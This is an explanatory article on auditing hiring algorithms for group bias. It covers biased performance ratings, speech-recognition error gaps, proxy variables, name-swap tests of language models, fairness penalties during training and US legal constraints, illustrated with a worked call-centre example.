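Impact ratio = 21.2 / 30.9 = 0.69

The firm selects 309 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 212 of 1,000 from group B. The 97 people in group B who lose out would all have performed better than the weakest people selected from group A. Yet the model looks equally accurate for both groups, because the ratings contain the same error as its predictions.

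The people selected from group B also perform better on average, because they had to meet a higher standard. Their true performance averages 1.37, against 1.14 for those selected from group A. But their supervisors will give them an average rating of 1.07, so they will look slightly worse in the firm's records.

A real model would probably reproduce only part of the penalty. It can lower group B's scores only if some of its predictors correlate with group membership, as speech and word choice often do. If none did, both groups would get the same average score, and the model would appear to overpredict group B's performance when the firm compared the scores with the biased ratings.

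### Accurate records of unequal opportunity

Suppose that the supervisors are fair and that group A really performs better, because more of its members went to good schools or had earlier jobs where they could practise. Is an accurate model biased because it gives group A higher scores?

The professional standards for hiring tests imply that the model is not biased, because a given score predicts about the same performance in both groups. For example, applicants who score 4.0 will do about equally well whether they are from group A or group B.

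Researchers who speak of historical bias would call a gap between groups in the outcome unfair even if the outcome was recorded accurately. Hickman and colleagues describe an argument that we should judge the fairness of the opportunities people had over their lives as well as that of the selection process. In the United States, for example, children from poor households generally attend schools with less money. The model may also prolong the gap, since the people it rejects do not get the experience that would have improved their later scores.

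Both sides can agree on the facts but disagree about whether an employer that did not cause the inequality should have to address it, and statistics cannot settle that disagreement. It still matters whether the ratings are accurate, because the remedies differ. The firm should correct or replace inaccurate ratings. Changing accurate ones makes the outcome less accurate, so the firm might do better to train people or recruit more widely.

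### Shrinking the gap in the training data

Developers often don't know why groups differ on the outcome, but they can try to shrink the gap before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, using data from 2,501 applicants for service jobs in the United States. The outcome was the company's decision to pass or fail each applicant at screening. The company passed 60% of White, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants, which gives impact ratios of 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

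The predictors came from a questionnaire and transcripts of recorded interviews. Before training, the researchers oversampled Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed. They either repeated real applicants or generated artificial ones, each with values at a random point between those of two similar real applicants. They added or removed such cases to produce training data with impact ratios from 0.6 to 1.4, where a ratio above 1 favours the minority groups. They trained 9,702 models using different predictors, algorithms and splits of the data.

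The gap in the scores changed roughly linearly with the gap in the training data, but the slope was shallow. When the Black/White ratio in the training data rose from 0.6 to 1.4, the average ratio in the test sample rose from 0.69 to 0.84 for models that used the questionnaire, and only from 0.86 to 0.93 for models that used interviews. The next table shows the most accurate model of each kind, with half of all applicants selected.

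| Predictors | Training data | Accuracy | Black/White ratio | Hispanic/White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Original | 60.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Questionnaire | Gap removed | 58.7% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Interviews | Original | 69.6% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Interviews | Gap removed | 69.7% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Both | Original | 70.6% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Both | Gap removed | 69.3% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

All of these models stayed below the usual threshold of 0.8 even when the training data had no gap. Even at a training ratio of 1.4, the best model with both kinds of predictor had a ratio of about 0.79 between non-White and White applicants, and its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. Adding artificial applicants worked about as well as repeating real ones. The effects were probably small because oversampling changes the model's weights but not the applicants. If the groups give different answers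 to the questions that best predict passing, their scores will still differ.

The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because "accuracy" here means agreement with the company's past decisions, and Zhang and colleagues had no data on job performance. If the company's screeners were biased, a model that agreed with them less often might have been better.

The alternative is to change the recorded outcomes, which computer scientists call massaging. A developer might add 0.3 standard deviations to every rating in group B, or turn some of the group's narrow failures into passes. Oversampling leaves each record as it was and changes only how often it counts. In the worked example, adding 0.3 would make every rating correct. Oversampling could equalise the average ratings by repeating the best agents in group B, but their ratings would still be too low.

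Massaging is hard to do well because the firm rarely knows how large the error in its ratings is. If there is no error, massaging trains the model on false records. Hickman and colleagues recommend oversampling because it needs no new data, works with any kind of model and has little effect on accuracy. Oversampling is sensible when nobody knows the cause of the gap. If a firm has good evidence of how far its supervisors marked people down, correcting the ratings is more direct.

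In the same article, Zhang and colleagues also studied what can go wrong when the gap is real. They proved that if a flexible model limits adverse impact only because it is required to, its scores will almost always have predictive bias, even when every predictor is free of it. The model cannot use race to score applicants, so training favours weights that use the other predictors as a proxy for race. This can penalise minority applicants who resemble the majority, some of whom may be the best qualified. The proof defines bias relative to the recorded outcome, so if that record is unfair, some of the apparent bias may be correcting for the unfairness.

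### What an auditor can check

An auditor can begin by asking who chose the outcome, what else they considered and why they thought it represented good performance. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that starts after this choice "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". The health-care model supports their argument, because it would have passed any test that compared its predictions with costs.

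The auditor can then repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment by training the same model on several outcomes. The call-centre firm might try supervisors' ratings, the share of problems agents solve on the first call, and the number of complaints. If group B makes up 12% of the people selected when the model predicts one outcome and 22% when it predicts another, the firm should find out why before choosing between them.

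To study the raters, the firm can ask several supervisors to score the same calls, some from recordings and some from transcripts without names. If group B's ratings improve when supervisors cannot hear the agents, accent is a likely cause of the lower ratings. Comparing supervisors with one another also helps, provided the firm did not give some of them weaker agents.

Objective records are useful but not automatically fair. Customers may complain more about agents with foreign accents, and agents on the night shift may get harder calls. Similarly, in criminal justice, Bao and colleagues point out that people miss court dates because of work or transport, though researchers often treat a missed date as a sign of flight. They note that some researchers supplement arrest records by asking people whether they have reoffended, which captures crimes the police missed.

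When no better record exists, the auditor can still test how much the conclusion depends on the raters. Bao and colleagues mention this kind of sensitivity analysis as one response to biased outcomes. Suppose the auditor sees the gap of 0.3 in the call-centre ratings but does not know how much of it is the supervisors' fault. With the cut-off at 0.5, the possibilities look like this:

| Assumed rater bias | Real gap in performance | Selection rate for group B without the bias | Impact ratio without the bias |
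|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 21.2% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 24.2% | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 27.4% | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30.9% | 1.00 |

A bias of about 0.12 standard deviations would push the ratio below 0.8. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, that is about a tenth of a point, which a supervisor could easily deduct without noticing.

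## Whether the predictors are fair

The call-centre model could score applicants unfairly even if it learned from perfectly fair ratings, because it bases its scores only on its predictors. The third question on the checklist is whether the predictors capture the same thing, equally well, for every group. The fourth is whether groups differ on the predictors and, if they do, whether the job justifies using them.

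### Irrelevant and missing information

A predictor can include something irrelevant, which psychologists call contamination, or leave out something relevant, which they call deficiency. Hickman and colleagues illustrate both with structured interviews, which focus on evaluating the applicant's answers. Software that scores these interviews partly on facial expressions is contaminated, because facial expressions are not part of the answer, while software that ignores the applicant's words is deficient.

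Like errors in supervisors' ratings, both faults become measurement bias only when they affect one group and not others. If the software gives points for smiling, for example, an applicant with partial facial paralysis will lose points in every interview, however good their answers are.

Deficiency can do similar harm even when every measurement is correct. Suppose performance at the call centre depends equally on what agents say and on how composed they sound. Group B is 0.4 standard deviations better than group A on what they say and 0.4 worse on composure, so the two groups perform equally well. A model that measures only composure, and measures it perfectly, will score group B 0.4 standard deviations below group A.

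Whether a predictor is irrelevant depends on the job. Hickman and colleagues would treat speaking rate as contamination in a structured interview. But talking to customers is a call-centre agent's job, and the firm could argue that pace matters to those customers. It would need evidence from the work, such as faster speakers solving more problems per shift. A correlation with supervisors' ratings is weaker evidence, because supervisors may just like people who talk fast.

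### Errors in speech recognition

The best-studied fault in interview predictors is in the transcript. If the transcript is wrong, so is every predictor computed from it.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the person said. Suppose an applicant says "I asked the customer what went wrong and fixed it", and the transcript reads "I ask the custom what went wrong and it". The software replaced two of the ten words and dropped one, so the error rate is 0.3. It also lost "customer", the only customer-related word in the sentence, which the call-centre model would have counted.

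In the classic study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of those of White speakers' recordings.

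Koenecke and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. It probably lay in how the systems processed sound, because the gap was just as large when Black and White speakers said identical phrases. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, since the systems could recognise 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. The Black speakers' sentences were also slightly easier to predict, on average, for language models similar to those in the systems.

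Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine, and the difference from White speakers was statistically clear in eight.

The next table shows how such error rates could affect the call-centre score. It assumes that applicants in both groups say 20 customer-related words on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and that the software misses these words at its overall error rate. The scoring rule gives 0.35 points per standard deviation.

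| Speech recognition | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, White speakers | Ratio | Resulting gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, 2020 (average) | 35% | 19% | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 2026 test | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| Whisper-large-v3, 2026 test | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 | 0.01 |

The 2020 recordings were conversations and the 2026 ones were read aloud, so the rows do not measure progress exactly. But they show why the ratio can mislead. Qwen3 has the worst ratio of the three because it makes so few errors for White speakers, yet it damages scores much less than the 2020 systems did. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap. For a model that counts words, the absolute difference matters more.

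Results for accents are less predictable. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, compared with 17.6% for Whisper-small, a much smaller model from the same family. About half of the larger model's errors were words that nobody had said. It often repeated a phrase in a loop and occasionally made up new content. Applicants may pause to think during an interview, and inserting silence into recordings can make such problems worse. For Whisper-small, adding silence equal to a quarter of the recording's length raised the ratio between the worst and best accents from 3.2 to 15.

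Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, compared 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. In each dataset they measured the gap in error rate between a standard American or British accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two datasets. Because they chose the worst accent each time, these figures don't represent a typical applicant with an accent. Large changes in error rate from one system to the next may matter more to an auditor. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, one system's error rate was 65 points higher than that of the system released before it. A vendor that changes its speech recognition should therefore repeat the test.

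Newer products can take in speech and answer in speech. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones.

An average error rate does not show which words a speech recognizer gets wrong. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied two features of that dialect in 10,036 utterances. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly caused errors in that word. The second kind of error could matter more for a model that counts words such as "refund" and "request", even though it barely changes the average.

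### From transcripts to interview scores

The calculation in the table is a worst case of sorts, because one word count carries a large weight. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, tested more realistic models on two samples of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed each interview once by hand and four times with software, then trained and tested scoring models on each set of transcripts.

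The commercial services were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons by race, sex and whether English was the speaker's second language. But the interview scores showed no meaningful measurement bias. The models' scores matched the original scores about as closely in each group, and the gaps between groups changed little. This is probably because an interview contains hundreds of words, many of them redundant, so some can be lost without changing the model's overall score.

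This is the most direct evidence available, and it is reassuring about the groups the study covered. The study checked whether the models' scores departed from the original scores, so it does not show that the original scores were fair. It also provides little evidence about people whose speech the software hardly recognises.

A complaint by the ACLU (2025), the American civil-liberties organisation, concerns an Indigenous deaf woman who had worked for the software company Intuit for several years, with good feedback and annual bonuses. She applied for a promotion, had to take an automated video interview from the vendor HireVue, and was turned down. According to New England Biz Law Update (2025), the complaint cites research in which software got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, and HireVue has denied the allegations. In the call-centre model, losing half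 of the customer-related words would lower an applicant's score by about 0.55 points compared with someone whose error rate was 2.8%.

Transcript errors may also lower a recruiter's opinion of a candidate. In an experiment described in *Lost in Transcription* (2026), subtitle errors lowered viewers' opinions of both the speaker and the content. Viewers penalised speakers with standard and non-standard accents equally for errors, but software makes more errors for some accents, so speakers with those accents could still be penalised more overall.

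Even a perfect transcript preserves differences in how people talk. All the language models tested in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave lower ratings to interview answers with hedging language, such as "I think". Unless the job requires people to sound certain, this penalty contaminates the scores, and it becomes measurement bias if one group hedges more than another. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models consistently scored 100 transcripts from Indian job seekers lower than 100 from British job seekers. That gap alone doesn't establish bias, because the two groups gave different answers.

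An auditor can repeat the transcription experiment on a small scale. The firm pays people to transcribe a few hundred interviews, with enough from each group to allow a comparison, and runs the model on both the human and the software transcripts. If one group's scores rise when the transcripts are correct, the software's errors are lowering that group's scores.

### Proxies for group membership

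A proxy is a predictor that carries information about a protected characteristic. A postcode often carries information about race, and the way someone speaks can also reveal protected characteristics. Some proxies are relevant to the job. A lifting test is a proxy for sex, but a warehouse may need people who can lift.

Hickman and colleagues use the term "potential bias" for how well the predictors reveal a person's group. To measure it, an auditor trains a second model to guess each person's group from the same predictors, then tests it on new people. One way to express the result is how often the model can tell which is which when given a random person from each group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

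*Gender differences in language*, a paper from the interview vendor Sapia, uses this method. The researchers trained some models to predict gender from applicants' raw text and others to predict it from the personality and skill measures that Sapia computes from that text. Comparing the models' accuracy indicates how much information about gender the measures filter out.

A model can often identify a group even when no single predictor gives it away. Suppose that groups A and B differ by 0.4 standard deviations on each of k predictors, and that these predictors are otherwise unrelated to one another. The combined separation between the groups is

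D = 0.4 × √k

and the model can tell two people apart with probability Φ(D / √2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. One predictor gives 61%, and 25 give 92%.

A high result proves that the predictors contain information about group membership, but the selection model may not use it. Voice pitch, for example, predicts a speaker's sex fairly well but has no effect on the scores if its weight is zero. Predictors that give a high result may also be relevant to the job, as the lifting test illustrates.

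A very low result means the auditor's model could barely tell the groups apart. If no possible model could tell them apart, no score computed from those predictors could differ systematically between them. But the auditor's model may fail only because it is too simple or has too few people to learn from. Equal predictors can also conceal measurement bias. If group B uses more customer-related words than group A but the transcript omits the extra ones, the groups will look identical when group B should score higher.

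### Why leaving out race or sex is not enough

Some computer scientists call a model fair if it does not use demographic information to score people, a standard known as fairness through unawareness. This standard is too weak because other predictors can act as proxies for demographic information. Whether a model may use demographic information is mainly a legal question about training.

Return to the supervisors who mark everyone in group B down by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and perform equally well, and that the model has only the weak proxies just described, none of which has anything to do with performance. With a large training sample, ordinary regression reproduces this share of the penalty:

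share = 0.25 D² / (1 + 0.25 D²)

| Weak proxies | How often a model can tell the groups apart | Share of the penalty reproduced | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 4% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 81% | 29% | 0.09 |
| 25 | 92% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 100 | over 99% | 80% | 0.24 |

With 100 proxies, which is not many for interview software, the scores contain most of the supervisors' bias, even though the model isn't given anyone's group and no single proxy looks alarming. A real model would also have relevant predictors, but they would not remove the penalty because they don't explain it in this example.

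The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) reports that deleting the gender field reduced a gender disparity in language models' decisions but did not eliminate it, probably because the candidates' names were still there.

### Tracing how group membership affects a score

A proxy for group membership can be legitimate or not, and a correlation does not distinguish the two. Causal definitions of fairness try to do so by asking how group membership comes to affect a score. For an applicant's national origin, the call-centre firm might draw three paths:

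national origin → accent → transcription errors → fewer customer-related words → score

national origin → languages spoken → number of customers the agent can help → score

national origin → jobs open to the person in the past → experience → score

Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's score would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to another group. The comparison must also change everything that follows from group membership, which might include the applicant's accent, languages and career. If any of these differences changes the score, the model fails the test.

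Fair inference is less strict because it allows legitimate paths. The path through languages is probably legitimate if customers need agents who speak them. The path through transcription errors is illegitimate because those errors have nothing to do with the applicant's ability. People will disagree about the third path for the same reason they disagree about outcomes that accurately record unequal opportunity.

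Hickman and colleagues point out that the common shortcut of changing only the group label in the data is too simple, because doing so can't affect the score of a model that does not use the label.

The main objection to the full versions is that nobody can trace all the paths. Men and women may use language differently in countless ways, and these differences vary between cultures. Hickman and colleagues cite a review by Verma and Rubin that calls such definitions impossible to test. Their claim seems right if the aim is to certify that a model is fair.

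They reply that the exercise still makes people examine each predictor. A firm that tries to draw a path from credit scores to performance on the phone will struggle to identify the steps between them. Credit scores reflect past discrimination, and their relevance to most jobs is unclear. Hickman and colleagues describe a practical rule that follows from this, which is to start with predictors that have a known, meaningful relation to performance, even if groups differ on them, and add others only if they do not increase adverse impact.

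Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a test that needs no complete diagram. The auditor lists the protected characteristics and their known proxies, sets them all to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the person again:

shift = original score − score with the listed proxies changed

Suppose the call-centre model scores an applicant 3.9 before the change and 4.1 after it. The shift is −0.2, and with a cut-off of 4.0, the applicant misses an interview because of the proxies. Such a result is useful because it identifies a decision that somebody can review.

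Barach tried the method on census data about income and on the COMPAS data about reoffending. It was very accurate at detecting decisions that proxies had changed, but Barach defined those decisions by running the same test, so the accuracy is not surprising. Correcting them did not bring the ratio of selection rates between groups to the usual threshold of 0.8, because predictors that counted as merit, such as education, were also correlated with group membership. The test also misses any proxy that nobody listed.

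### Changing only the name

Changing only the group label becomes informative when a language model reads the whole résumé, because the name is then one of the inputs. Researchers give the model two copies of the same résumé, with names associated with different races or sexes, and compare its answers. The method comes from experiments in which economists sent fictitious applications to real employers.

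Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 6,006 real American job advertisements. They made four pairs of candidates for each advertisement, 24,024 in all, and asked the models whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers provide evidence of bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a difference of 2.1 percentage points over all pairs. It also favoured men.

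None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points, and female names, by up to 5.8, while some showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align the models may have reversed the bias. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one earlier model.

Other experiments have found bias in different directions. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes tests in which résumé-ranking software favored White-associated names in 85.1% of cases and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These figures show how often a preference appeared, but not how large it was. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation of 22 language models in 70 professions in which nearly all the models favored women.

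Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers ask the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. Male versions received higher average estimates than female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8%. A model could therefore invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less.

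The versions in this experiment differed in more than the name, since the men's résumés used words such as "decisive" while the women's used words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues ran a follow-up with 300 résumés in which both versions had the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

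The choice of signal for a group matters in general. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. It also describes a preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that study, asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did.

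Finding no difference is hard to interpret unless the researchers show that their test could have found one. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) notes that studies rarely do this. An auditor could give the model a deliberately biased instruction and check that the test detects the bias. The auditor should also use the deployer's own model, instructions and job advertisements, since another model may even show a difference in the opposite direction.

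An audit that only compares groups with each other can miss an effect that names have on every group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) therefore included résumés without names in its audit of eight AI platforms. One model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had no name. Another model rated a well-qualified candidate higher when the résumé had a name of either gender.

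Webster also asked whether the platforms were competent to judge résumés, which a name-swap test cannot show. A program that gives everyone a score of 3.5 will treat every pair of names identically. So will a model that rewards long résumés, whether or not people who write them do the job better. Such a model could also disadvantage a group whose members write shorter résumés, and the test would miss this because both versions of each résumé are the same length. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that good results on past recruitment data do not prove that a system improves hiring or job performance. The firm has to compare scores with how people later did in the job to find out whether the scores predict performance.

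## What the model is trained to optimise and what it may use

Once a firm has chosen an outcome and a set of predictors, software could still learn many different rules from them. Developers choose among these rules with a loss function, a formula that turns a model's mistakes into a single number. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise this number, so anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the weights. The fifth question on the checklist is whether the developers optimise for accuracy alone or also for a smaller gap between groups.

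### A penalty for the gap

In ordinary regression the loss is the average squared error. If a supervisor rated an agent 4 and the model predicts 3.5, the error is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. A gap between groups adds nothing to this loss, so a developer who wants a smaller gap has to put it into the formula:

loss = average squared error + λ × (average score of group A − average score of group B)²

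The developer sets λ (lambda) before training. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary model, and raising it sacrifices more accuracy to reduce the gap. Squaring the gap makes it count equally whichever group it favours.

The call-centre rule has three predictors and gives 0.30 points for each standard deviation of speaking rate. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large and differ only in that group A speaks one standard deviation faster. Speaking rate then creates a gap of 0.30 points. If the predictors are otherwise unrelated, the penalty leaves the other two weights alone and changes the weight on speaking rate to

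weight = 0.30 × 1.25 / (1.25 + λ)

where 1.25 is the variance of speaking rate in the whole sample (1 within the groups and 0.25 from the difference between them). If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the results are:

| λ | Weight on speaking rate | d | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
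| 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Setting λ to 1 removes a third of the gap and lowers the correlation by only 0.02, because squared error hardly changes when the weights move slightly away from their best values. Later reductions in the gap lower the correlation more.

No other weights on these three predictors would give a higher correlation with an equally small gap. A set of models like this, in which improving one measure always means worsening the other, is a Pareto frontier. A model with a correlation of 0.54 and a d of 0.30 would not be on it, since setting λ to 2 does better on both. The calculation rules out such models, but somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and an auditor should ask who decided and why.

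Psychologists know the approach mainly from *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007). The method calculates evenly spaced points along the frontier, from the most accurate model to the one with the smallest gap, and the employer chooses one of these points.

### Removing predictors or penalising the gap

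Vendors commonly say that they reduce gaps between groups by removing the predictors that cause them. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) compared this with penalising the gaps during training, using video interviews of 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one American organisation. The organisation had performance ratings for the 13,518 it hired. The predictors came only from the interview transcripts, with 15,517 recording whether an applicant had used a particular word and 768 coming from a language model that takes account of context.

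Both methods started from ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to limit overfitting. In the first, the researchers removed the 100 predictors that ranked worst on a measure of their contribution to the gaps, retrained the model and repeated this 40 times. In the second, they kept every predictor and penalised gaps by ethnicity, gender and age together. The last column below is calculated from their values of d, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread and a cut-off that 30% of White applicants pass.

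| Method | Correlation with performance | Black/White d | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Remove 1,000 predictors | 0.509 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Remove 4,000 predictors | 0.418 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.488 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Penalty weight 100 | 0.482 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

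With the gap at 0.07, the penalised model has a correlation of 0.488, compared with 0.418 for the model with 4,000 predictors removed. Rottman and colleagues explain that removal drops a predictor entirely, while a penalty can just reduce its weight. Even after removal, if the ratings differ between groups, training still rewards the model for rebuilding the difference from the remaining predictors.

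Their ranking probably made removal look worse than it had to. It divides each predictor's contribution to the gap by its contribution to the predictions, which should protect useful predictors. But in a linear model the size of the weight appears in both and cancels out:

(weight × group difference) / (|weight| × standard deviation) = ± group difference in standard deviations

The procedure therefore ranks the predictors that widen the gap by how much the groups differ on them and removes them in that order, regardless of how much each one improves prediction.

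The unpenalised model also had a larger gap than the ratings it learned from, 0.62 against 0.44. Suresh and Guttag call this learning bias, and it can arise without prejudice in the training. A model cannot predict everything about performance, so its scores vary less than the ratings do. Dividing the same gap in points by this smaller standard deviation gives a larger result.

The penalty has a practical advantage when a firm has performance ratings only for people it hired. The error term requires those ratings, but the gap term requires only each applicant's answers and group. Data from rejected applicants can therefore help reduce the gap among the people the model will score.

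All five researchers worked for HireVue, the vendor, and the study covers one employer and uses a single-item measure of performance. Software guessed the applicants' groups from their names and a still image, with a reported accuracy of 87% for ethnicity. The smaller gaps also came with more over- and underprediction for particular groups, a conflict to examine at the testing stage.

Other researchers have since tested the penalty in simulations and on six real assessments (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*). Scoring with the penalty often predicted about as well as traditional scoring and consistently carried less risk of adverse impact. It performed much like the Pareto method, which becomes slow to compute with many predictors.

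Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, concludes that such methods have reduced adverse impact only slightly and have slightly weakened prediction. That describes Zhang and colleagues' experiments with oversampling fairly well, but not a fall in d from 0.62 to 0.05, at which point the model explained a quarter less of the variation in performance than it had before.

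Developers can also combine methods, though there is still little evidence on how well this works. Hickman and colleagues report that averaging several corrected models tends to reduce fairness, while applying methods in sequence, such as oversampling and then a penalty, can do better than either alone.

### Gains that shrink with new people

A penalty can fit chance patterns, just as ordinary training can. In a sample of 300 people with 30 from group B, the standard error of the gap on any one predictor is about 0.19. Training will favour predictors on which those 30 people happened to do well, and some of the improvement will disappear when the firm scores new applicants.

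Song, Wee and Newman (2017) measured this loss by simulation in *Diversity shrinkage*. They chose Pareto weights in samples of different sizes and applied them to new data. For a mix of cognitive and other tests, such as personality questionnaires, the loss was sizeable in samples of 500 or fewer. For a set of cognitive subtests, it was usually negligible in samples of 100 or more. The loss was larger when the weights had produced a large improvement in the original sample. Even so, in samples of at least 100, Pareto weights typically did better on new data than weighting every test equally.

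Hickman and colleagues use this work to set a minimum of 300 cases for reducing the gap between two groups in a traditional selection system. More groups require more cases. The figure looks too low for the mixed tests that Song and colleagues simulated. A model with thousands of predictors can also fit many more chance patterns than one with a handful of tests, so it is safer to treat 300 as a floor.

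Small firms have some options. Speer and colleagues found that the penalty worked better than the Pareto method in samples below 150 when the model used individual test items. *Diversity shrinkage of pareto-optimal solutions in hiring practice* (Song, 2018) derived formulas for estimating the loss in advance. Any vendor that reports a smaller gap should be able to show it in people whose data were not used to choose the weights.

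### Settings and equally accurate models

The developer sets some of a model's numbers instead of learning them in training, such as the strength of the ridge penalty (λ) or the number of layers in a neural network. Developers usually try several values and keep the most accurate. Hickman and colleagues warn that this can increase bias if nobody checks the gaps between groups, and report that considering both accuracy and the gaps can shrink a gap without losing accuracy.

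How much this helps depends on how much the candidate models differ. Before adding any penalty, Rottman and colleagues compared nine combinations of algorithms and predictors. Correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.56 and the Black/White gap (d) from 0.55 to 0.62. The gender gap varied more in relative terms, from almost zero to 0.10. Picking the best of the nine could therefore have reduced the Black/White gap by at most 0.07. A penalty weight of 0.3 reduced it by 0.21 and lowered the correlation by 0.013.

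The choice of model still matters legally. The Uniform Guidelines, which American federal agencies issued in 1978, suggest that when two procedures are equally valid, an employer should use the one with the smaller group difference. Hickman and colleagues warn that an employer could be liable for rejecting a model with less adverse impact. An auditor should therefore ask to see the rejected models as well as the chosen one, with their accuracy and group differences.

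### Where group information may enter

To calculate a gap, a developer has to know who belongs to which group, but under the sixth question on the checklist, it is a fault for a model to use a protected characteristic to score people. Hickman and colleagues reconcile the two by letting developers use group information while they build a model, as long as the finished model can score an applicant without it.

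| Practice | Does scoring require the applicant's group? | Hickman and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Race or sex as a predictor | Yes | Disparate treatment |
| A separate model for each group | Yes | Disparate treatment |
| Predictors transformed differently for each group | Yes | Disparate treatment |
| A separate cut-off for each group | Yes | Disparate treatment |
| Oversampling before training | No | Probably legal |
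| A penalty for the gap during training | No | Probably legal |
| Choosing the model with the smaller gap | No | Probably legal |

Transformations are the easiest to miss because they can look like routine data cleaning. Suppose that men at the call centre speak at an average of 160 words a minute and women at 150, both with a standard deviation of 10. If a developer standardises speaking rate separately for each sex, a woman who speaks at 160 gets a value of 1 and a man at the same rate gets 0. At 0.30 points per standard deviation, she scores 0.30 points higher than he does. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting test scores in this way. The same reasoning rules out software that changes borderline rejections into acceptances for one group only.

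In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial make-up of those who passed. Hickman and colleagues conclude that an employer should reduce a model's gap before using the model, not after seeing whom it selected.

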